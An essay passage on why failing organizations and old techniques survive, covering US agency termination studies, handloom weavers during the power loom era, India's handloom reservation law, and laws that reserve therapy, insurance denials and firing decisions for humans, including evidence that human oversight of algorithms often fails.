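Meyer and Zucker explain why people want a failing organization to continue, but somebody also has to pay for it. In *Successful Failure*, Seibel (1996) asked how such organizations can raise money at all. He argued that some people must have an interest in the failure and in remaining ignorant of it. In his view, nonprofit organizations suit these interests because of both their structure and their ideals, while competitive markets and the public sector of a democracy do not suit them well.

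Suppose it would cost a city $50 million a year to house everyone who sleeps on its streets, and no majority on the council will vote for that. The council gives a charity $1 million instead. If the charity published how few people it had housed, voters might ask for the other $49 million or for their $1 million back. The council is better off if the charity stays small and well-meaning and nobody measures its results. A business that served its customers this badly would lose them, but the people the charity serves don't pay for it.

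Some evidence about charities is consistent with this. Caroline Fiennes, who directs the advisory group Giving Evidence, suspects that British charities leave most of their research unpublished, according to Devex's *Are development organizations failing to learn from failure?*. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Failure in Philanthropy* says that foundations too rarely carry out a programme as planned and then learn from a good evaluation that it had no effect.

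But charities would also hide poor results if they thought their funders wanted success, and then the funders would be misled. Some funders say they want to hear bad news. Talia Milgrom-Elcott of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, quoted in *The Power of Failure* (2012), cares more about whether a team can correct its course than whether it fails. A funder of the kind Seibel describes might say the same in public, though. Funders' actions after an independent evaluation finds poor results would be better evidence. A funder who wanted results would change the programme or stop paying for it, while one who wanted ignorance would stop paying for evaluations.

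Seibel may also be too generous to the public sector. In 1997 Japan's elected government was still promising that the banks would need no public money, so it had good reason not to find out how bad their loans were.

### Counting dead agencies

People most often expect failing organizations to last in the public sector. In 1964 Ronald Reagan called a government bureau "the nearest thing to eternal life we'll ever see on this earth". He seems to have adapted the line from Senator James Byrnes, who said something similar in 1933 (Downsizing Government, *Government Program Immortality*, 2010).

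In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 (15 percent) had disappeared by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He counted 426 agencies that the United States government created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies, research institutions and a few other kinds, and found that 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

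The two studies cover different lengths of time, so yearly rates are a fairer comparison. Kaufman's figures imply that about 0.3 percent of agencies ended each year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so 251 endings works out to 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

Much of the difference comes from Kaufman's use of two snapshots, 1923 and 1973. If the government had created 100 agencies in 1930 and 3.8 percent of the remaining ones ended each year, only 19 would be left by 1973. Kaufman's method would count those 19 and miss the other 81, which existed in neither snapshot year. The agencies that already existed in 1923 had also survived their early years, when termination is most likely. Lewis and Daniel Carpenter later estimated in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency begins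 work.

Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, and Lewis cites evidence that such agencies have a more favourable environment than independent regulators. The agencies of the two periods may differ too, since those from before 1933 were more likely to have a basis in statute, which makes an agency harder to abolish.

Lewis's definition of an ending also raises his number. He did not count an agency that only changed its name or moved whole to another department, but he did count one whose name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff were still doing the same work. Under this definition, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the National Biological Service and the Bureau of Mines count equally as endings. Congress abolished the Commission in 1995 and created a Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining functions. The Service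 lost its independence that year, and most of its people and work went to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau lost its staff and most of its functions.

Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organizations die and found the highest rates in the American federal government. Private firms, which she had expected to rank first, came second. If a government reshuffle counts as a death and a company's internal reorganization does not, some of that gap comes from how the studies define death.

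### Why agencies end

Lewis estimated what raises or lowers an agency's risk of ending with a proportional hazards model, in which each circumstance multiplies the ordinary risk for an agency of that age:

risk this year = ordinary risk at that age × e^(sum of coefficients)

The coefficient for a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began is 0.52. Since e^0.52 is about 1.7, a yearly risk of 3 percent becomes about 5 percent. Lewis's other estimates convert in the same way:

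| Circumstance | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's founding | 1.7 |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 2.6 |
| The agency was meant to be temporary | 3.7 |
| Congress created the agency by law | 0.5 |

The agencies most at risk are those that began when one party controlled the whole government and now face a government controlled entirely by the other. Lewis estimates that their risk is more than three times as high. Having a separate budget line, which he used as a sign of size, made no clear difference.

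Divided government protects agencies because their defenders need to control only one branch. Those defenders are often members of Congress. Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) quotes Paul Light, a professor of public service, on how a proposal to merge programmes brings out "the mothers and fathers in great distress". These members defend agencies much as workers and suppliers defend organizations in Meyer and Zucker's theory, and both groups may have no particular reason to act until somebody proposes a closure.

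Saving money seems to be a weaker motive for closing agencies than one might expect. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when deficits were high, perhaps partly because closing an agency can cost money at first.

None of this measures how well the agencies worked. Lewis argues that politicians' judgments of failure depend on their party, and gives the Reconstruction Finance Corporation as an example. Congressional investigations in 1950 and 1951 convinced both parties that outsiders were influencing its loans. The Democrats wanted to put the agency under a single administrator, while the Republicans wanted to abolish it.

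An agency can also make enemies by doing its job. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics published forecasts of cotton prices that some members of Congress disliked, and a survey of a Mississippi community that angered Southern conservatives with its comments on race. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies. Agencies do face selection, but it favours those with friends in power, so a bad agency backed by a broad coalition may outlast a good one that lacks such support.

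Politicians know this and try to protect their agencies in advance by designing them to be hard for later governments to control, which political scientists call hardwiring. Lewis doubts that this gives much security, since the next government can abolish the agency. Still, his own estimates suggest that creating an agency by law halves its risk of ending.

Testing whether poor performance shortens an agency's life requires measuring performance separately from survival. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Not With a Bang, But a Whimper*, measured performance in more than 1,000 Texas school districts over four years, but they set closure aside because it is rare and because governments can keep a barely functioning organization open indefinitely. They gave the example of the Selective Service System, which keeps a register for a military draft that ended in 1973.

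They tested the common belief that bureaucracy makes public organizations fail, and found no link between the size of a district's bureaucracy and its failures to deliver what was asked of it. Only having many goals and having a harder task consistently predicted failure. A government that closes an agency for its poor record and gives the same work to another may therefore see similar results from the replacement.

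## Why handloom weavers stayed at work as their pay fell

A shop owner with no better job available may stay open on an income that would make other owners close. More than 200,000 cotton weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain were in a similar position. They worked on handlooms, mostly at home, while factories were beginning to install steam-powered looms. Between 1806 and 1820 their pay fell by more than half, yet their number grew.

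Merchants known as manufacturers ran the trade. They gave out yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid weavers by the piece. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, explains that spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful in the 1780s, so manufacturers needed many more weavers. His estimates for Britain are:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
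|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

The share of weaving done on power looms rose from about 5 percent in 1815 to 95 percent in 1845. Before power looms spread, weavers had what historians call their golden age. In the 1770s they earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, and Allen calculates that from 1793 to 1817 they earned 93 percent more than they would have at that ratio.

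Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, according to the statistician George Wood's figures, cited in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in weight in 1797–1804 to 103 in 1818–25.

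On Wood's figures, most of the fall in weavers' pay came before the 1820s, though Allen dates the collapse to that decade. Power looms still wove a tenth of the cloth or less in those earlier years, so something else was already lowering pay. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* likewise argues that when the weavers struck in 1813, there were too few power looms to have caused their distress.

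### Why weavers did not leave

A weaver who owned his loom needed little money to keep working, because the manufacturer supplied the yarn. He was better off staying unless other work paid enough more than his weaving income, after upkeep of the loom, to cover the cost of moving. The price of the loom and the time he had spent learning to use it did not affect this choice, because he could not get them back by leaving.

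Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, the family had 46 shillings and 9 pence (a shilling was 12 pence) left for food, clothing and everything else in 1814, and 7 shillings and 9 pence in 1833.

S. J. Chapman (1904) reports in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* that hiring a loom had become ordinary by the start of the nineteenth century, and that a journeyman who worked on someone else's loom got about two thirds of the price of the piece. These weavers could save the rent by quitting, so they had less reason to stay than weavers who owned their looms.

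Factory workers earned 124 pence a week in 1820, a quarter more than handloom weavers, but factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. Even if handloom weavers had taken every one of those jobs, more than nine in ten would have remained handloom weavers. Factories also preferred women for the power looms, because they could pay them less. Reluctance to move may have mattered later. The historian David Landes blamed the weavers' "obstinacy and tenacity" for their slowness to move, and Cunningham writes that the handloom weaver clung to his freedom over his hours and habits.

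Handloom weavers had few other jobs to move to. The Select Committee on Emigration, in a report reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, told Parliament in 1827 that most other trades already had more workers than they needed. It supported a plan to raise £75,000 to settle about 1,200 families in the North American colonies, or about £62 each. A family near Colne could earn about £38 that year, so the move would have cost more than a year and a half of its income. Many country weavers also rented a few acres at high rents, which they paid partly from weaving and which did not fall with the price of cloth.

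Economists disagree about how much skill handloom weaving took. Allen treats the high pay of the golden age as a return on a scarce skill, while Acemoglu and Johnson describe weaving as easy to learn. The level of skill made little difference to a weaver thinking of leaving, because skill at the loom did not raise pay in a coal mine.

### How a lower piece rate delayed the power loom

Allen compares the two techniques on a standard cotton cloth for printing, sold in pieces 29 yards long. A good weaver made about two a week by hand. The cost of a hand-woven piece was

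yarn + manufacturer's other costs + weaver's weekly pay / pieces per week

The cloth cost 300 pence at the prices of 1800 to 1817. It would have cost 245 pence if weavers had earned 70 percent of a labourer's wage, as in the 1770s. Halving the weaver's pay would have lowered the price by only 18 percent, because about 189 pence of the cost was yarn.

A power loom's cost per piece depended on its speed, measured in picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) per minute. A faster loom spread the cost of the mill, the steam engine and much of the labour over more cloth. The dressing machine, invented in 1803, also lowered the cost per piece. It stiffened the yarn with flour paste before the yarn went on the loom, so weavers no longer had to keep stopping to do this, and one weaver with an assistant could run two looms.

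| | Actual pay, 1800–17 | Pay at 70% of a labourer's |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a hand-woven piece | 300 pence | 245 pence |
| Speed at which power became cheaper, with a dressing machine | 33 picks a minute | about 70 picks a minute |
| When power looms reached that speed | about 1803 | about 1820 |

William Horrocks's power loom, the first to succeed commercially, averaged 35 picks a minute. A good hand weaver averaged 65, allowing for stops to mend broken threads. Horrocks could still compete because his mill ran 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who worked there earned less than hand weavers.

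Lower pay would thus have kept power looms out of this kind of cloth for about 17 more years. Weavers' pay did eventually fall that far. Wood's figure of 99 pence a week in 1820 is 16 to 20 pence a day, against about 27 for a builder's helper, so weavers were back to roughly 70 percent of a helper's pay. Power looms then ran at about 65 picks a minute, so hand weaving had probably become competitive again on this cloth. This didn't last, because Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 brought the average speed to about 76 picks, and it reached 100 by 1836 and 130 after 1842. The comparison is rough because Allen's costs are for 1800–17, and yarn prices, among other things, changed later.

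The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann thought that hand weaving was still competitive for one common cloth in the mid-1830s, and that power weaving became cheaper only when better steam engines arrived in the 1840s. John Lyons, whose thesis supplied most of Allen's data, objected that von Tunzelmann had assigned one power loom to each weaver when two was normal. Evidence from 1834 quoted by Chapman supports Lyons, at least for Bolton, where 733 workers ran 1,466 power looms. Allen adds that, on his figures, power looms were by then fast enough to make weaving cheaper than by hand even with one loom per weaver.

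Weavers also tried to raise their output. The Oldham diarist Rowbottom described in the 1820s how some wove two or three narrow pieces side by side and then cut them apart. Chapman says this helped only a little and very briefly.

Allen also thinks the golden age led to the power loom, because a machine as slow as Horrocks's was worth using only while weavers were expensive. If weavers had been cheaper, inventors would have had to pay for years of further development before selling anything, and he concludes that they might never have done so. His cost model makes a delay plausible, but it gives less support to "never" because it can't show what later inventors would have tried.

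### Other reasons for the delay

Early power looms wove coarse cotton first and medium cloth later. In Bolton, known for finer goods, 7,000 to 8,000 hand weavers were still working in 1834, about ten for every power-loom worker. Power looms were only beginning to weave the best muslins in the 1830s. In 1840 investigators doubted whether machines would ever suit fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls.

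Handloom weavers kept some work because power looms could not yet weave the fabric. Cheap labour also kept them making fabrics that power looms could already weave. Cunningham quotes an official named Symons, who wrote in 1839 that "the exceedingly low rate of wages alone" kept many of these fabrics on the handloom. Better machines would probably take away the first kind of work, while the second also depended on how little pay weavers would accept.

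Handlooms also suited irregular demand. The mill in Allen's model had 100 looms and cost £4,531 to build and equip. At 15 percent a year for capital and 10 percent for wear, that came to £1,133 a year whether or not the looms ran. In 1819 John Kennedy listed the need to keep power looms constantly at work among their disadvantages. A manufacturer who used cottage weavers could stop giving out yarn when orders fell, and the weavers bore the loss. Cunningham reports that in the west of Scotland, work for hand weavers practically ceased in bad times.

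Cottage weavers were less useful when a customer was in a hurry. According to a report of 1840 quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, an employer could not predict to within two or three weeks when all the cloth would come back from the villages. Some manufacturers could promise a delivery date for power-woven cloth, so they could sell it even when it cost a little more.

Poor relief also kept some weavers at the loom. Cunningham quotes an official named Henderson, who found in 1833 that parishes in the weaving districts commonly helped able-bodied weavers with more than two children under ten by topping up the family's earnings to 2 shillings or 1 shilling and 6 pence a head. On the higher scale, a family of six was entitled to 12 shillings. If the piece rate fell until the family could earn only 9, the parish paid the other 3 out of local taxes. Weavers still had a reason to work because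 the parish based the allowance on what an industrious weaver could earn.

But relief can't explain why weavers stayed in the 1810s. Oldham had no such allowances in 1824. By 1827 the emigration committee reported that local funds in many distressed districts were nearly exhausted and some of the poorer taxpayers needed help themselves. Relief probably mattered most in the later years, for older weavers with few other prospects.

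New entrants explain more of the early fall in pay. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 while weekly pay fell by 59 percent. Irish immigrants joined the trade in the west of Scotland, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, weavers from similar, declining trades moved into silk and linen. Cunningham quotes William Hickson, who investigated the trade for the government in 1840, on how this lowered pay. A weaver who couldn't find work at the usual rate would offer to work for less, and a manufacturer would take the chance to build up stock he had no orders for. The entrants hurt the weavers but helped hand weaving last by making it cheaper.

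### How far pay could fall

Weavers tried to stop their pay from falling by asking the authorities to enforce an old law that let magistrates set wages, but Parliament repealed its wage clauses in 1813. About 10,000 weavers went on strike that year, and strikers went to jail because organizing a strike was then a crime. A legal minimum rate would have protected the weavers who kept their jobs, but if it had held the price of hand-woven cloth near 300 pence, power looms would probably have replaced them sooner.

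Without a legal minimum, weavers' pay could fall until a family could no longer live on it or its members could earn more elsewhere. In Allen's example, even unpaid weavers could have lowered the price of a piece by at most 37 percent, because the rest was the cost of yarn, which the mills also had to buy. Power looms meanwhile kept getting faster. Historians think many hand weavers worked longer to produce more, up to 14 or 16 hours a day by the 1830s, but they could not keep adding hours.

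Weavers left the trade in large numbers only when other work was available. From 1835 to 1847 their number fell from 188,000 to 53,000, as cotton factories took on 57,000 more workers and the railway age created new kinds of work. Hickson thought that young men were either earning better wages or giving up the trade, while many old men stayed at the loom with failing sight and limbs. People everywhere told him in 1840 that there were almost as many cotton handlooms as ever. Wood's estimate for 1839 is 135,000 weavers, little more than half the peak, so either these people were wrong or many looms had no full-time weaver.

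### Irish linen and wooden ships

Linen weaving in Ulster shows the effect of better alternatives more clearly. Power looms for cotton could weave linen with minor changes, and Ulster's manufacturers had close ties with Britain. Yet in the 1840s they still used handlooms, which British cotton manufacturers had almost abandoned. Ulster weavers worked for about a shilling a day. The Famine of the 1840s killed or drove abroad so many people that wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms. William Charley, who wrote about the trade in 1862, gave rising wages as the reason. According to a later study by Kevin James that Allen cites, the change was slow even then, because the looms needed further adjustments.

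Cheaper materials, like cheaper labour, can keep an old technique in use. In *On the Persistence of Old Techniques* (1973), which influenced Allen's paper, the economic historian Knick Harley argued that North American wooden shipyards survived into the age of metal ships because their inputs became cheaper.

Suppose a wooden ship costs £12 a ton, made up of £5 for timber, £5 for labour and £2 for everything else, and the price of a metal ship falls from £13 to £11. The wooden shipyard can match that price if timber and labour each become 10 percent cheaper. Timber might, because fewer wooden ships mean fewer buyers for ship timber. The weavers' yarn could not become cheaper for them alone, because the mills bought it too. An old technique therefore lasts longer when its inputs have few other uses, and its suppliers keep it going by accepting less. Timber has a minimum price, though, because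 nobody will fell and haul a tree for less than the work costs.

### India's handlooms

Hand weaving is still a large occupation in India, where it has legal protection. The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985 lets the national government reserve certain kinds of cloth for handlooms. The first list had 22 items, and the government later cut it to 11, including certain saris, towels, bed sheets and shawls. Power-loom owners challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. The law resembles India's former policy of reserving products for small firms, except that it reserves them for a technique.

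India's fourth handloom census, for 2019–20, counted about 3.5 million weavers and workers in related tasks such as winding yarn, down from about 4.3 million in the census ten years earlier. Nearly three quarters of the 3.5 million were women. About two thirds of the weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70.

Low pay probably does at least as much as the law to keep these looms in use. The law covers only some products, and it is hard to enforce because a buyer may not be able to tell a power-loom copy from a hand-woven sari. Many of the women weave at home between other household work and might otherwise have no paid work. The law does not stop weavers from leaving for better pay, and the number of workers fell by nearly a fifth between the two censuses even though the listed products remained reserved.

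## Laws that reserve work or decisions for humans

India's handloom law reserves certain kinds of cloth for one technique. Many other laws reserve work or decisions for people, and some recent ones do so with AI in mind. These laws take four forms. Licensing laws let only licensed people sell a service, such as therapy. Liability rules make a person or an insured firm pay for harm, so someone has to take responsibility for the work. Human-decision mandates require a person to make or approve a decision, such as refusing to pay for an operation. Company law can require directors to be human. The work reserved can range from a whole occupation, under a licensing law, to a few signatures a year, under a rule about directors.

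### Illinois's ban on AI therapists

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 1, 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless it is "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims and keep notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. It can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

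AI therapy services can't enter this market, so they can't take clients from therapists by charging less. But the Act protects only what it defines as therapy, and it exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. "Therapeutic communication" also has to take place in a clinical or professional setting. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot's reply to someone who describes a panic attack at home, even if the reply is much like a therapist's.

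The stated purpose of Illinois's act prohibiting AI therapy is consumer protection. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of its aims that also includes "protecting the jobs" of the state's therapists. The law could achieve either aim without the other. For example, a licence can protect the therapists who hold it even if it does nothing for their clients.

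### What licences do to entry, prices and quality

Licences keep people out of occupations. *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, 2019) compared places on either side of American state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not, and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by an average of 17 to 27 percent. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, 2013) found that 29 percent of American workers needed a licence and that those workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. Part of that pay difference may come from abilities that the survey did not measure.

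Customers pay part of the cost of these laws. American states differ in how much they let nurse practitioners, who have more training than ordinary nurses, do without a doctor's involvement. Kleiner and colleagues estimated in 2016 that strict rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent. They found no effect on infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance, both of which one would expect to fall if the rules made care safer.

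Evidence that licences improve quality is harder to find, but it exists. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began to license midwives. Mark Anderson and his co-authors compared places that did so at different times and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. A 2020 study by Chiara Farronato and colleagues looked at an online market for home repairs and similar services. Stricter licensing there came with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. They paid attention to reviews and prices and hardly noticed whether a worker had a licence.

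Licensing probably improves quality most where customers can't judge the work and mistakes do serious harm. A mother in 1910 could not look up a midwife's record, and a bad choice could kill her, while customers in the online market could read reviews, and a bad paint job is easy to see and redo. Therapy seems closer to midwifery than to painting in both respects, though nobody yet has comparable evidence on the Illinois law.

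### How ride-hailing got round the taxi medallion

New York capped the number of its taxis in 1937. Each taxi needs a medallion, a metal plate on the hood that authorizes it to pick up passengers who hail it on the street. The city had 11,787 medallions for decades after the Second World War and only 13,587 in 2018.

The medallion protected its owner more than the driver. Many drivers rented a medallion and a car for more than $100 a shift, so the owner collected most of the value of the shortage. An owner could also sell the medallion, and its price depended on how long buyers expected the shortage to last:

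price = next year's income / (interest rate + expected yearly rate of decline)

Suppose a medallion brings in $60,000 next year after costs and the interest rate is 6 percent.

| Buyers expect the income to | Price of the medallion |
|---|---|
| grow 2% a year | $1,500,000 |
| stay the same | $1,000,000 |
| fall 10% a year | $375,000 |
| fall 25% a year | $194,000 |

The price of a taxi medallion can fall by four fifths before the income from it falls. In New York, medallions sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and less than $200,000 by 2018.

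Uber and similar companies did not need medallions, because the city also licensed cars that passengers book in advance and had set no limit on their number. Booking by telephone used to be much slower than hailing a taxi, so the two kinds of car hardly competed. A smartphone app made booking almost as quick as hailing. The number of bookable cars rose from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018, and by July 2017 Uber was providing more rides a day in the city than the yellow taxis. The taxis kept their exclusive right to street hails throughout, but fewer passengers needed to hail a car.

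Uber was only part of the reason medallion prices fell. A 2019 *New York Times* investigation reported that prices had risen from $200,000 to more than $1 million between 2002 and 2014 while drivers' incomes barely changed, and attributed the rise to reckless lending. Some of the price lost after 2014 had therefore never reflected the value of the protection. Many of the borrowers were drivers who had bought their own medallions, and after protests in 2021, the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans of up to $170,000 each.

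Taxi drivers lost less than owners when Uber arrived. *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), by Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, compares American cities before and after Uber's arrival. Employed taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to those in cities Uber had not yet entered, but the number of people in conventional taxi jobs did not fall. The number of self-employed drivers rose, presumably because many of them drove for Uber. As with the handloom weavers in the 1810s, new entrants lowered pay before they reduced the number of workers.

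Part of Uber's advantage came from wasting less time. Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, found that the share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was about 30 percent higher for Uber drivers than for taxi drivers. Likely reasons include better matching software and taxi regulation. Licences kept rivals out, but they also made taxis less efficient, because a taxi that took a passenger out of the city where it was licensed often had to drive back empty.

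Competition seems to have improved taxis too. Scott Wallsten reported in 2015 that complaints per taxi trip in New York fell as Uber grew, and that complaints in Chicago about rudeness and broken credit card machines also fell.

The result depended on how the law defined the protected work. Courts in Spain and Germany stopped Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, and Uber withdrew it in France in 2015. Uber mostly came back with licensed drivers, so licensing survived there, although taxis still lost customers to Uber. New York's old cap had not covered bookable cars, but in 2018 the city restored part of its limit on entry by stopping most new licences for them. This protected the drivers who had already entered the market. The city also set minimum pay for app drivers at $17.22 an hour after expenses.

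A law that reserves therapy for humans may still let chatbots take therapists' clients, just as ride-hailing apps took taxis' customers without the right to pick up street hails.

### Liability

A law can let software do a job and still require somebody to answer for the results. In Illinois, a therapist who uses AI for notes or records must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Software has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, so a person or a firm has to be responsible.

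Liability protects human workers only if their mistakes cost less per case than the software's. Suppose a human reviewer makes a mistake in one case out of 5,000, software makes one in 10,000, and each mistake costs $500,000. Expected damages are then $100 a case for the human and $50 for the software. An insurer that knew these figures would charge less to cover the software, and liability would speed up the replacement of people. If the software's error rate were one in 1,000, or if nobody knew what it was, the insurer would charge much more to cover it or refuse to.

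Liability may therefore protect people most while a technology is new. Liability rules also don't require a human if a firm can pay. California requires manufacturers that test self-driving cars on public roads to have $5 million in insurance, a bond for that amount, or proof that they can cover it themselves. A solvent company can meet that requirement for a taxi without a driver.

### Doctors who decide on denials of care

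American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the field, may decide that a treatment is unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's clinical history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

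Insurers may still use software in these reviews if it meets certain conditions. For example, it may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. A denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This gives the professional a little more reason not to sign carelessly, because the treating doctor can call and ask about the denial.

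The law's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, cited figures showing that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2 percent of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Appeals that rare can correct only a small part of any errors, which is a reason to check decisions before they reach patients.

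### Whether the human actually decides

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denied it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had met this requirement. Its software marked a claim for denial if the test or procedure was not on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 cases took ten seconds.

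At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 150 doctors over the two months.

Proper review would have changed which claims Cigna denied, as well as how long denials took. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve damage test to its list. It had been paying every claim for the test without looking at the file, and it estimated that listing the test would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial reviewed by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If that applied to the nerve test, refusing a claim after proper review would have cost more than paying it. The duty to review had protected patients by making small denials unprofitable. Signing denials in batches removed that protection,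 though a doctor's name still appeared on every letter.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients could appeal, although Cigna predicted in an internal document that only 5 percent would. Cigna customers in California sued over the practice, according to The Hospitalist, and the company called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

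A law that requires a doctor to approve claim reviews gives an insurer that relies on people more protection the longer its rival's doctors spend on each case. Suppose one insurer pays nurses and doctors $40 a claim to do the whole review. Its rival uses software that does most of the work for $1, but must by law have a doctor, paid $150 an hour, approve the result.

| Doctor's time per claim | Rival's cost per claim | Cost gap |
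|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 190% |
| 1.2 seconds | $1.05 | 190% |
| 4 minutes | $11.00 | 114% |
| 10 minutes | $26.00 | 42% |
| 15 minutes | $38.50 | 4% |

The four-minute row is also from Cigna. An article that the doctors' group PNHP reposted describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

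California's newer rule is more specific than the older ones about what the doctor must consider, but it does not set a minimum time. Its reach is also limited because federal law keeps states from regulating health plans that large employers fund themselves.

Human oversight may not work even when reviewers spend longer on each case. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm and shifts the blame to the employee who approved its output.

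Some of the evidence for Green's view comes from experiments. In one he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would commit new offences or miss their court dates. Their predictions were less accurate than a risk-scoring algorithm's, even when they could see its score. They also could not tell how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were. The participants were not judges and had only a short description of each defendant.

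But trained professionals can also accept software's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent. Even the most experienced, who were not signing in batches, corrected less than half of the errors that a human check was supposed to catch.

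The European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk AI systems understand the systems' limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on them too much, and be able to override them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people will usually have to confirm each match separately. The second person helps only if they do not simply accept the system's match as well.

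Green would instead require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the kind of human oversight the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would also have to approve first. Under this rule, a government would have to test a doctor's ten-minute review before relying on it.

### Firing by software

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law under which an employer, from July 1, 2027, "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the employee that it used the system.

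CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a copy of the law with its earlier drafts, shows that an earlier version required the human reviewer to investigate independently, while the final version lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. If a system recommends firing a waiter because of low customer ratings, a manager may be able to satisfy the law by confirming that the ratings are low, without asking whether they are low because the waiter worked the busiest shifts.

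The law doesn't define "primarily", and lawsuits over the word are likely, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Europe has had a similar problem with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling made it harder for a lender to avoid the rule by having an employee give final approval. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission has since proposed replacing the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An early compromise draft among member states dropped the idea, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

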